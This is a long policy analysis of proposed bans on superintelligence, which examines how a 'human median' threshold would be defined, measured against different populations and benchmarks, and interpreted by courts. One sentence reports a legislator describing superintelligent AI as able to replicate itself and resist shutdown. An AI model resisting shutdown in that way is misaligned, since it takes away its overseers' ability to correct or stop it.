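The treaty's limit is a tenth of the level at which the Sanders–Casar pause would apply and a hundredth of the level in the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose some beneficial AI, that the US would give up its technological lead, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They judge these drawbacks smaller than the risk of extinction. They exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars, but a general model that would have helped doctors diagnose rare diseases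 could be illegal because of its size.

They also admit their definition of AI may be too broad and suggest refining it so that it clearly leaves out harmless programs such as spellcheckers. A narrower definition would risk letting a developer switch to a new kind of AI that it did not cover.

ControlAI's draft would affect fewer large models but could severely punish some useful work. Security companies break into their clients' networks to find weaknesses before criminals do, and an AI that did this unaided would save them a lot of time. To build one, a developer would have to improve the AI at one of the four skills. The draft specifically rules out good intentions as a defence, so the developer could face life in prison even if the AI was meant to protect hospitals from hackers. A court would probably be lenient, but few companies would want to rely on that.

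A developer would also find it hard to know in advance whether its work was legal. An improvement is "material" if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in the skill. Ministers could publish test scores as a guide, but the scores would not be conclusive. If a model's success rate on a hacking test rose from 20% to 24%, experts might disagree about whether the increase was meaningful or due to chance. A median rule avoids this problem if it names the population and the tests.

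The offence of automated research has a different weakness. The research would be legal if a human approved the AI's aims and methods before each stage, and the draft does not require this person to understand what they are approving. The draft disregards "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the four skills, but it does not repeat those words for research. A company might therefore stay within the law by paying someone to approve every stage without reviewing it. A judge could well decide that this was not real approval, but a criminal law should not leave the point uncertain. The draft also contains simpler mistakes that Parliament could easily correct. For example, the section on fines for neglecting precautions refers to subsection 13(7), which is about ministers reviewing their own assessment, when the offence is in 13(9).

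A bigger difficulty is that the word "superintelligence" gives little idea of what these proposals would ban. Out-Law reports that when Sobel introduced the bill, he described superintelligent AI as "an entity in its own right" that could improve and replicate itself and resist attempts to shut it down. Someone who supported banning that might be surprised that the bill would also cover a modest improvement in an AI's ability to earn money. The treaty's title also refers only to superintelligence, but most of the people it restricted would be training much weaker systems.

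Supporters can fairly answer that the rules have to be broad because nobody knows exactly which step leads to disaster. Scher and colleagues give this uncertainty in their treaty as the reason for banning activities that move towards ASI without reaching it. ControlAI's draft also requires ministers to explain to Parliament, before they impose the precautions, how each one reduces a specific risk and why, taken together, they restrict no more than necessary. Ministers must review that explanation at least every six months. The draft does not require the same explanation for the ban on automated research, which carries a much heavier penalty.

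## Which people the word "median" would count

A median rule, unlike a limit on computing power, requires people's test scores, so someone must first decide who takes the tests. Researchers who define AGI have chosen different groups of people, and the same AI can score above one group's median and below another's.

### Three populations from one company

Google DeepMind researchers alone have compared AI with three different populations. In 2023, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* ranked AI against adults who have the relevant skill. In March 2026, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues proposed in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of a US high-school diploma. In June, Genewein and colleagues put AGI at roughly the median individual performance of "today's humans". Shane Legg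 and Allan Dafoe co-wrote all three papers, so the differences don't come from rival groups of researchers.

Counting only skilled adults makes a ban apply later, sometimes much later. About 1 US adult in 200 is a lawyer. If every lawyer is better than every non-lawyer at summarising a contract, the median lawyer is better than 99.75% of adults, which puts the lawyer about 2.8 standard deviations above the average adult. The invented AI from the earlier sections scored +1.8 at summarising legal documents. It is therefore far above the median adult and well below the median lawyer. More generally, if a share *s* of adults have a skill and all of them outperform everyone else, their median is at this point among all adults:

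percentile of the median skilled adult = 1 − *s*/2

The formula gives the ordinary median for a skill that everyone has and the 99th percentile for a skill that 2% of adults have.

It is easy to define a rating against one population and then justify it by comparison with another. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert", which on their scale means at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults. Their reason was that its pictures are better than most people can draw. But most people are not skilled illustrators, so this reason supports a lower rating. A regulator could make the same mistake, and a criminal case could depend on it.

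Burnell and colleagues wanted to sample widely, but they chose people who had finished school because they also wanted to predict how AI would perform in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop fully only as adults and through formal education. Under their procedure, people and AI systems would do the same tasks, covering ten mental faculties such as memory, attention and social cognition. Researchers would then calculate what share of the people each system outperforms on each faculty.

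Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match the cognitive capabilities of "at least 50% of the human sample". That is true of each faculty separately, but not of all ten together. If the faculties correlated at 0.5, only about 1 person in 11 would be below the median on all ten.

The company's blog post announcing the framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), omits the schooling requirement and describes the baseline as "a demographically representative sample of adults". A legislator who copied the blog post instead of the paper would set a somewhat lower bar.

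"Today's humans" is broader still because, read literally, it includes children. About a quarter of the world's people are under 15. If all of them scored below everyone older, the median human would score at the 33rd percentile of people aged 15 and over, about 0.4 standard deviations below that group's median. Genewein and colleagues presumably did not mean to count young children, but a statute would have to exclude them explicitly.

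### Adults' scores by country and schooling

The best data on ordinary adults come from the Survey of Adult Skills, which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs about once a decade. The 2023 survey tested people aged 16 to 65 in 31 countries and economies. The OECD's *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023* gives average scores of 260 for literacy, 263 for numeracy and 251 for "adaptive problem solving", on a scale from 0 to 500.

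Adults' skills differ enough between countries that the median would depend on which countries were counted. Finland came top in literacy, numeracy and problem solving, according to the Israeli website Madan, while Israel averaged 244, 246 and 236 respectively. These averages are means, not medians. The country tables in the OECD's *Do Adults Have the Skills They Need to Thrive* also list mean scores, along with the share of adults at each level of proficiency.

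The medians can be estimated from the shares of adults with low scores. Madan reports that 36% of Israeli adults were at Level 1 or below in literacy, compared with an OECD average of 26%. According to the OECD's *Survey of Adult Skills 2023* (2024), people at Level 1 can understand short texts and organised lists when the information is clearly indicated. Level 1 ends at 225 points. If scores follow a bell curve, these shares and the mean scores imply a standard deviation of a little over 50 points for both Israel and the OECD average. The medians would then be close to the means, and Israel's median in literacy would be about 0.3 standard deviations below that of the average participating country.

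An AI that scored 250 on this literacy test would be at about the 55th percentile in Israel but only the 42nd in the average participating country. If both countries banned AI at or above the median adult's level, and literacy were the only task, the AI would be illegal in Israel and legal in the other country. A treaty that used national medians would therefore set a different threshold in each country, and a developer could choose the country with the most skilled population, where the threshold would be highest.

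The OECD notes that adults with similar levels of formal education often have markedly different skills, depending on how good their schools were and how much they have used what they learned. Some people with little schooling do well because they learned at work. A rule that excludes people without a diploma therefore moves the median less than it would if schooling determined scores.

US Census figures for 2022, which *Have We Reached AGI?* (2024) reproduces, give an idea of how much less. Among Americans aged 25 and over, 9% had not finished high school and 37% had at least a bachelor's degree. The table shows how far the median would rise, in standard deviations of the whole adult population, if the law counted only people with a given education:

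| People the law counts | Rise if schooling fully determines scores | Rise if schooling and scores correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| US adults who finished high school (91%) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Adults who finished secondary school, in a country where half did | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| US adults with a bachelor's degree or more (37%) | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Burnell and colleagues' schooling rule would hardly matter in the United States, because it would exclude few people there. It would matter much more in a country where half of adults left school early, and in any worldwide sample.

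### Why there is no global median

No existing test gives a median for the world's adults. India and China, which together have over a third of the world's people, did not take part in the OECD's survey, and neither did most poor countries. The survey also excludes people over 65 and tests only three skills. To measure a global median, researchers would have to test a random sample of adults in hundreds of languages, including adults who cannot read, and make sure that translation did not make the questions harder or easier.

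Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to estimate the missing results. They took questions from five published collections of human test results and used language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. The estimates had to allow for age, access to education, forgetting after school, health and language. Much of the original data came from children, including 15-year-olds who took the international PISA tests, so the models had to estimate, for example, how much algebra a 50-year-old remembers.

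Nobody knows the true global results, so Romero and colleagues checked the method on a smaller problem. They gave the models results for part of a group, such as its younger members, and asked them to estimate the whole group's results. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for schoolchildren, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points. An error of 14 points could make a question that 50% of the world can answer look like one that 36% can.

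On TIMSS, the more international test, the adjustment seems to have lost information. Before any adjustment, subgroups' results had a correlation of about 0.83 with the whole group's, while the models' predictions had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.7. Romero and colleagues also acknowledge that the error grows with cultural distance, which is greatest for the people existing tests leave out. They expect better models and data to help. For now, estimates like these can help researchers compare benchmarks, but they are too uncertain to use in deciding whether someone has committed a crime.

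### Educated adults and workers

*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, compares AI with a "well-educated adult". A full score represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, whether or not they have a degree. The sample questions include the molecular shape of sulfur tetrafluoride and the role of Iran's Guardian Council. Most adults could answer neither question and many graduates would miss at least one, so this standard is well above the median adult.

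*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates this definition highly for specifying its reference class precisely, which seems too generous. Hendrycks and colleagues say which abilities the person has, but not how to find such people or what share of adults they are. Two regulators who each recruited 1,000 "well-educated adults" could get quite different medians. The sample questions are also specific to English, and the listed abilities include knowledge of English usage, so a professor in Shanghai who has never studied English would fail that part.

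OpenAI's charter refers to "economically valuable work" but does not say which humans an AGI must outperform. The natural comparison is with people who do the job, since writing better contracts than someone who has never written one proves little. But the wording also allows a comparison with adults in general, which would put the line much lower for specialised work.

Measuring AI against paid work also leaves out people without paid jobs. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, point out that OpenAI's definition assumes other kinds of activity are less valuable. Someone who cares full-time for a disabled parent may be excellent at planning, persuasion and judging what people feel, but would not be in any sample of paid workers. *Unsocial Intelligence* also describes AI researcher Nils Nilsson's older "employment test", which measures progress by the share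 of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. That test does not need a median, but somebody has to decide what is acceptable.

The table compares the candidates. "Later" means that an AI would have to be more capable before the ban applied to it.

| Population | Who uses it | Data | Trigger point, compared with all living adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| All living adults | Close to the "today's humans" of Genewein and colleagues | Only estimates, such as those by Romero and colleagues | The same |
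| One country's adults | The OECD, for its national results | Three skills, in 31 countries and economies | Later in countries with high scores, earlier in those with low scores |
| Adults with secondary schooling | Burnell and colleagues | The OECD's results by level of education | Later, especially where many people leave school early |
| Well-educated adults | *A Definition of AGI* | Norms for some psychological tests, but no agreed sample | Later |
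| Skilled adults or workers in an occupation | Morris and colleagues (skilled adults) and, on one reading, OpenAI's charter | Scattered exam and workplace results | Later, and much later for rare skills |
| People who took a test | OpenAI, for GPT-4's bar exam result | Exam boards' records | Usually later, but it depends on who takes the test |

### One bar exam score and four ranks

In one example from the last row of the table, OpenAI announced when it released GPT-4 in March 2023 that the model had scored in the top 10% on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but the dispute about its result shows how much a rank depends on the people in the comparison.

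OpenAI reported a score of 298 out of 400. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, left that score unchanged and compared it with different groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| People who took the exam in February | Near the 90th percentile | Not given |
| People who took it in July | 68th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 42nd |
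| People who passed | 45th or 48th (the article gives both) | 15th |

The February group scores lower because most of its members have already failed in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and only 284 were first-time takers. In recent Illinois exams, the median score, converted to the national scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. An AI that scored 270 would have been above the median test-taker in February but below the median in July.

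Removing people who failed lowers GPT-4's rank again. Suppose that a share *f* of first-time takers fail, and that an AI passes with a score better than a share *p* of all first-time takers. Everyone who failed is below the AI, so its rank among those who passed is:

rank among those who passed = (*p* − *f*) ÷ (1 − *f*)

With *p* at 62% and *f* at 27%, the result is 48%. The AI performs as well as before, but the comparison no longer includes the people it beat most easily.

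A law against AI that scores at or above the median on this exam would have covered GPT-4 under the first three comparisons but not the fourth. The law would also have to specify whether the essays counted separately. In Martínez's calculations, GPT-4 was above the median of every group on the multiple-choice half, between the 69th and 86th percentiles, but below the median of every group on the essays.

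Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* quotes Martínez as saying that the fairest comparison is with first-time takers or, if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with lawyers, with people who passed. The researchers who ran the original test rejected his conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. His estimates for both groups of test takers assume that scores follow a bell curve, because the exam's administrators do not publish official percentiles. Both sides agree that the February figures put GPT-4 near the 90th percentile, but they disagree about whether February was the right month to use.

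None of these groups represents the median adult, who has never studied law and would probably fail the exam. Martínez also doubts that the exam measures a lawyer's work well, because it covers general principles instead of any state's actual law and relies heavily on multiple-choice questions. A legislature that wanted to know when AI could replace lawyers would need a different test and a different population.

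### Problems with real samples

Naming a population is easier than testing it. Romero and colleagues cite a review that found many AI evaluations used groups of people that were small or chosen for convenience, gave people different questions than they gave the AI, or did not report how uncertain the results were. Recent studies show how these problems arise, usually for good practical reasons.

Samples are small because testing people is expensive. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a test of language models' cognitive abilities, has 14,381 questions, too many for anyone to answer. Its designers chose 153 of them, which took people up to five hours, and recruited 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers. If people's scores follow a bell curve, the median of a random sample of *n* people has a standard error of about 1.25/√*n* standard deviations, which is 0.36 for 12 people, 0.21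 for 36 and 0.04 for 1,000. The three groups are a reasonable "intuitive reference point", as the designers call them, but their pooled median would not be the median of any population that a law might name.

If a task is so easy that most people get everything right, the median is a perfect score, and an AI that makes one mistake in 1,000 questions falls below it. On two of the abilities in *AwarenessBench*, people did so well in a pilot test that the designers set the human score at 100%. A statute should therefore use tasks hard enough that people's scores differ, or allow a small margin of error.

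A larger sample does not correct a bias in who is recruited. Many researchers recruit through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how language models respond to factual errors, found that the education levels of Prolific's participants differed by language. The researchers tried to balance the groups but could not find enough Chinese participants. Many people on the site have also been paid to evaluate AI, so they are more practised than the public at this kind of task. If such a group is half a standard deviation better than the average adult, its median will be half a standard deviation too high, however large the group is.

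Deliberate exclusions have similar effects. *GAIN* (2026), which tests how AI makes decisions when rules conflict with goals, collected 8,400 decisions from people aged 23 or older with work experience. It excluded students and full-time homemakers. These exclusions suit a test about following rules at work, but the result could not be used in a law based on the median adult, because students and homemakers are adults.

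*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 English speakers on Prolific to solve puzzles on a coloured grid. Their scores varied widely, often because some people tried harder than others. To represent "the average engaged human", the researchers took the 80th-percentile score out of 20 attempts at each puzzle. On a bell curve, that is 0.84 standard deviations above the median. Few individuals could match it on every puzzle, because it combines different people's scores on different puzzles. A court that relied on this "average" human score would therefore set the line much higher than the median. Paying people for correct answers would be a better way to deal with low effort.

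The same study screened out colour-blind people, which avoids mistaking poor colour vision for poor reasoning but also removes about 1 man in 12 from the population. Replacing the grids' colours with patterns would let them take part. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues describe a broader objection from disability advocates, who argue that standard intelligence tests ignore how disabled people perform in their normal social setting, with the support they usually have. A deaf person might do badly on a spoken test but very well with a sign-language interpreter. If a law counts all adults, its tests should measure what disabled people can do with such support, or the median will be too low.

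Time limits also matter because AI is fast. One test that Romero and colleagues used, from the UK Biobank health study, gives people two minutes to answer 13 reasoning questions. Many people would score higher with ten minutes, but a language model hardly needs the extra time. A short limit therefore lowers the human median and makes the ban apply earlier. Whether that is a flaw depends on the task, since speed is essential to driving but much less important to writing a will.

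The last difficulty is deciding which tools to allow. Lawyers take the bar exam without books, but GPT-4 was trained on so much legal text that Martínez compares its position to taking an open-book exam. Burnell and colleagues think researchers should test an AI system with its built-in tools, because that is how people use it, and should give human participants the same tools. They admit that this can defeat the purpose of a test. A history quiz, for example, measures searching instead of memory if everybody can search the internet.

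Better reporting would expose many of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, how the developers recruited them, what qualifications they had and which resources they could use. It also calls on developers who have no human baseline to explain why. Readers could then see that a "human" score came from 12 engineers, but reporting would not stop anyone from using such a score, so a criminal law has to set the sample itself.

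### A sample clause

A statute that used a median would have to settle all of these points and the breadth requirement. Here is one way to do it. The figures are only examples, but the law would need a figure in each place.

> (1) No person may develop or operate an AI system that reaches the adult median on at least 80% of the tasks in the Schedule. (2) The adult median for a task is the median score of a random sample of at least 2,000 residents of this country aged 18 or over. The national statistics office must select the sample and weight the results to match the adult population by age, sex, schooling, first language and disability. (3) People who cannot do a task remain in the sample and score zero. The Schedule may not include a task on which half or more of the sample scores zero. (4) Each person takes the tests in their strongest language, with any support they need because of a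 disability. (5) People and AI systems have the time and tools that the Schedule sets for each task. (6) An AI system's score on a task is its average over at least ten attempts. (7) The statistics office must publish the medians before this Act comes into force. They apply until the legislature replaces them.

Subsection (6) is there because AI systems can give different answers to the same question. Without it, a prosecutor could rely on a system's best attempt while its developer relied on the worst. Subsection (7) keeps the line from moving as people become more skilled or start using better tools.

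Subsection (3) makes the biggest difference, because it counts people who cannot do a task at all. Most adults cannot translate from Finnish, for example, so their median score is zero and any machine would match it. The second sentence of the subsection is meant to avoid this problem. The median is also zero for breaking into secure networks and designing biological weapons. The Schedule would have to leave those tasks out, and a legislature worried about them would need a separate rule for dangerous skills, like the one in ControlAI's draft.

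## Whether existing systems have already reached the median

The sample clause bans operating an AI system as well as developing one. If a product already on sale reached the adult median on 80% of the scheduled tasks, its developer would have to switch it off on the day the law took effect. A median ban would then take an existing product off the market, whereas most supporters of a ban on superintelligence want to stop something that nobody has built yet.

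A recall is more disruptive than a precaution because people already depend on the product. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, individual subscribers and businesses can use that model for software engineering, science and financial analysis, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to it. Such a model is easy to switch off, and Anthropic has already suspended and later restored access to two earlier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it to their own computers, so a recall would mainly affect companies that keep their models on their own servers.

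A legislature could exempt models already on sale, but a company could then keep selling its current model while being barred from selling a safer replacement of equal ability.

### Scores on ten cognitive domains

*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, compares AI with a well-educated adult in ten domains of cognition. The domains are based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from over a century of test results. Each domain is worth 10 points, and an AI that scores 100% counts as an AGI. In reading and writing, for example, recognising letters is worth 1 point, while comprehension, composition and English usage are worth 3 each. The paper lists tasks but doesn't set a fixed exam. Anyone can grade an AI on those tasks using the best tests available at the time, so two graders may give somewhat different scores.

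| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describing the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solving problems in algebra and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed dates | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
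| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising a rotated shape | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a picture | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4 scored only 27%, largely because it could not process images or sound and did very badly on unfamiliar puzzles. Of the 30 points that GPT-5 added, 13 came from mathematics and reasoning and 10 from vision and hearing. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to retain new information from recent experience. The memory tasks include remembering the name of someone the user met yesterday, which most adults can do. Both models also got none of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations (invented facts).

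Users can work around a model's poor memory by giving it a long record of past conversations each time. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and give no credit for it under long-term memory, because it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. A more lenient grader might compare the model to an employee with a bad memory who keeps excellent notes, and give it a higher score while agreeing with them about everything the model does.

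The scores do not show whether an AI has reached the median. GPT-5's score of 57% is not a percentile, and a typical adult would not score 100%, since the tests include calculus and ancient Greek sculpture. Burnell and colleagues object that existing measures of progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance. GPT-5 would match or beat typical adults in eight domains if they scored 4 out of 10 in every domain, but in only four if they scored 7. Real people's scores would also vary between domains. GPT-5 was probably above the median in general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, and clearly below it in storing memories.

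Newer models would probably score higher, but in August 2026 the project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a November 2026 paper about how people and AI affect each other's thinking, also used scores from the original study. Other tests suggest that some of the gaps have narrowed. GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, which includes reading charts. On the chart-reading test Chartography, Anthropic reports 73.4% for Fable 5.2, up from 44.8% for Fable 5.1.

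An AI with full marks in nine domains and none for storing memories would score 90%, but Hendrycks and colleagues say it would still have a kind of amnesia. It would not be an AGI under their definition, but it would almost certainly be illegal under a law that banned AI performing at the median human level on most tasks.

### Results on paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to measuring a job, using 240 freelance projects worth $144,000 in total. The Decoder says the projects came from 358 verified freelancers. The median project took 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. The projects include redesigning an engagement ring around a differently cut stone, making a cartoon advertisement for a tree-care company, and drawing a floor plan from site photos and measurements.

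In the test described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each AI gets the client's brief and files, a computer with over 30 professional programs, and up to 24 hours. Human judges then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. The AI's "automation rate" is the share of projects on which the judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

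The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Fable 5 reached 15.8% in summer 2026, and Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, or about 99 of the 240 projects. Anthropic also reports 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Even a score of 41.3% may understate how close Fable 5.2 is to professionals. If a second, equally skilled freelancer did every project, judges would rate the new work at least as good as the original about half the time, or more often if they saw many ties. A system as skilled as the professionals could therefore score well below 100%.

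Typical adults would do much worse than these freelancers. Most have never used 3D ring-design software, and a client would reject whatever they produced. If only 1 adult in 100 can do such work, the median ring designer is at the 99.5th percentile of all adults, and an AI could fail to match that designer but still outperform almost everyone. Fable 5.2's failures on the other 141 projects are therefore no evidence that it is below the adult median. A legislature also could not simply use the index as its median test, because most adults would score zero on many of the projects, and the sample clause excludes any task on which at least half of adults score zero.

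However, a prosecutor who relied on automated grading could accuse a company of crossing a legal threshold when its model was still far below it. To save money, the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to grade the projects and adjusted it until its average matched human judgments of older models. For the newer GPT-5.5, the AI judge gave an automation rate of 17.9%, while human judges gave 6.3%. The AI judge missed faults that a person could find by opening the files. On one project, GPT-5.5 had supplied an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude.

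Epoch AI, a research organisation, tests models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and holds them to the same standards as employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. Hong's November update with newer models, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for an employee. But someone who fell short of that standard could easily be above the adult median, since most adults would not get a job at Epoch either.

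Ordinary benchmarks tend to make an AI look more capable than it is. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmark designers prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. A low score against professionals can have the opposite effect, making an AI look worse than an ordinary person when it isn't.

### Tests against ordinary adults

The direct way to settle the factual question is to give AI systems and a representative sample of adults the same tasks, as Burnell and colleagues proposed. But the three profiles in their paper are of hypothetical systems. One falls below the human median in some of the ten faculties, another beats the median in all of them, and the last beats everyone in the sample.

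The question is hard to answer partly because good tests do not exist for all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues find large gaps in tests of attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. They also want the tasks to stay private, because a model trained on the answers would get a misleadingly high score. They want independent auditors to check both the tasks and the results.

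Typical adults still seem to do better than AI at some things. They remember what happened last week without rereading a transcript, and Hendrycks and colleagues also gave GPT-5 no points for keeping a musical beat or reacting quickly to images. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety reported that AI still could not reliably test a real-time video game by playing it, although many ordinary people could make a reasonable attempt. It also listed transcribing music as a weakness, but most adults cannot do that, so failing at it is little evidence about the median. Some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since.

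Task length does not predict whether people outperform AI. On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that took professionals longer. A legislature that listed only long, demanding tasks could therefore miss the quick, ordinary ones on which AI performs worst.

### Claims that AGI has arrived

OpenAI did not officially call GPT-6 Astra AGI when it released the model in September 2026, but its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" (Horne 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, and one founder thinks AGI is here*). *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler 2026) quotes him telling reporters that AGI was a "gray, fuzzy thing" and that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also said that the word no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

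Brockman did not propose a test that Astra had passed. Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term, which fairly describes how OpenAI used it that day. If a median ban were in force, a prosecutor could quote the same remarks in court, so executives would presumably stop making them. No government had to check the claim before the model went on sale. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the US review Brockman cited is voluntary and that Europe has no check before release.

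*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, has suggested that some leading models are already a kind of AGI and said that Claude can program about as well as the company's top engineers. That would put Claude far above the median adult at programming, but it doesn't show how Claude compares in other fields. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick was more cautious about Fable 5.2. According to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called it "almost" AGI or "jagged AGI" after asking it to start a profitable business and do original academic research, among other things.

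The same argument arose earlier over GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how Bubeck and colleagues claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 because it could solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, programming, medicine and law. Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI also alleged that GPT-4 was a form of AGI. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues gave the same model 27%. Both assessments can be accurate, because Bubeck and colleagues looked at the range of GPT-4's abilities, while Hendrycks and colleagues also counted the abilities it lacked.

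Genewein and colleagues define AGI by a median test, so their opinion bears most directly on a median ban. They treat AGI as a future achievement, perhaps a decade away or less, even though their report mentions that current AI has produced a proof about the equations of fluid flow and translated a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. But they do not test any system against their definition, and they say that their argument does not depend on when AGI arrives.

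Fletcher and Khan give a reason to doubt that such feats amount to general intelligence. Most tests have clear instructions and right answers, whereas people often show their intelligence when goals conflict, information is missing and nobody has explained the rules. They add that search engines have recalled facts better than any individual for at least a decade, and nobody calls them AGI. The comparison with search engines is less convincing for a model that can also write, program and plan. The point about clear instructions is stronger, and a legislature could address it by including messy, poorly explained tasks in its tests. Many ordinary people would also do badly on those, so the median might not be high.

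Better tests would settle some of these disagreements, but others are about what the law should require:

| Question | How to settle it |
|---|---|
| Does Fable 5.2 remember new information as well as a typical adult does? | Test both on the same tasks |
| How often would a second professional match the first on the Remote Labor Index? | Pay other freelancers to repeat the projects |
| Do written notes and internet searches count as memory? | The legislature decides |
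| Must an AI reach the median in every domain, or only in most? | The legislature decides |
| Should the comparison be with typical adults or with people who do the job? | The legislature decides |

Current evidence suggests that a median ban covering "a broad range" of desk-based tasks would already apply to Fable 5.2. GPT-5 scored highly in knowledge, writing, mathematics and reasoning in 2025, and Fable 5.2 can now match professionals on many projects that most adults could not attempt. A rule that covered "most" tasks would probably apply too, although that would depend on which tasks were listed. A rule that required the median in every domain might not apply, because Fable 5.2 may still fall short in memory. Even if Brockman's critics are right that Astra is not general enough to be an AGI, a loosely worded ban could still cover it.

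### Systems that are almost at the line

If a ban on AI systems that reach the human median adopts the Hawley–Blumenthal phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", a system that falls slightly short may still be illegal. A prosecutor would then have to prove only that the system could easily be modified to reach the median.

The Remote Labor Index provides an example of such a step. The Center for AI Safety gave models a tool for operating a computer and added a separate AI critic that reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for correction. The critic improved the results. If adding a critic could lift a system over the median, a court might well call the modification easy, and the system would then be illegal even if its developer had never added one.

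Safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic redirects many questions about biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models, so a regulator who tested the product as customers use it would underestimate Fable 5.2. The law would still count the hidden abilities, because Anthropic could presumably remove the restriction quickly. This makes sense for a law about dangerous AI, but it means a developer could not keep a model legal by limiting what customers can do with it.

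Memory is a harder case. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a small added module could store experiences by continually adjusting the model's weights. If the module worked perfectly, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 67%, and a system below the median only in memory would reach it in every domain. But building a module that works may be a major research problem.

The wording also leaves open who must find the change easy. A large developer can retrain a model in ways that its customers cannot, while anyone with the right skills can alter a model they have downloaded. US firearms law has a similar rule for guns that someone can "readily" restore to automatic fire, and courts applying it have considered the time, skill, equipment and cost involved. A ban on AI could limit each of these, such as to one week of work by two engineers and $10,000 of computing.

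Even those limits would cover more systems over time, because AI is making such work easier. Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for running machine-learning experiments and improving their results with little supervision. With AI's help, a change that takes engineers six months today might take a day in a few years. A model could then become illegal even though its developer had not changed it, because another company had released a better tool for modifying it.

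## How a court would read "human" when a law does not say which humans

A developer charged under such a law would probably start by disputing the word "human". Suppose prosecutors show that the invented AI from the earlier sections matches the median adult on eight of its ten tasks, and the defence shows that it beats the best person alive on only two. Neither side needs to challenge the other's tests. The prosecution has a strong case if "human cognitive performance" means a typical person's performance, but no case if it means the best person's.

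In a US trial, the judge decides what a statute means and the jury applies that meaning to the evidence. No court has yet interpreted a legal definition of superintelligence. The rules for interpreting statutes are mostly settled, but any account of how judges would apply them to such a definition is inference.

### Four possible meanings

Judges begin with what the words ordinarily meant when Congress passed the law. Here that leaves at least four candidates:

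| Whose performance | Main clue for it | Main clue against it | Covers the invented AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any person's, however weak | An AI level with one human has literally matched a human | The ban would cover harmless systems | Yes |
| A typical person's | People usually compare groups by their typical members | The word "superintelligence" | Yes |
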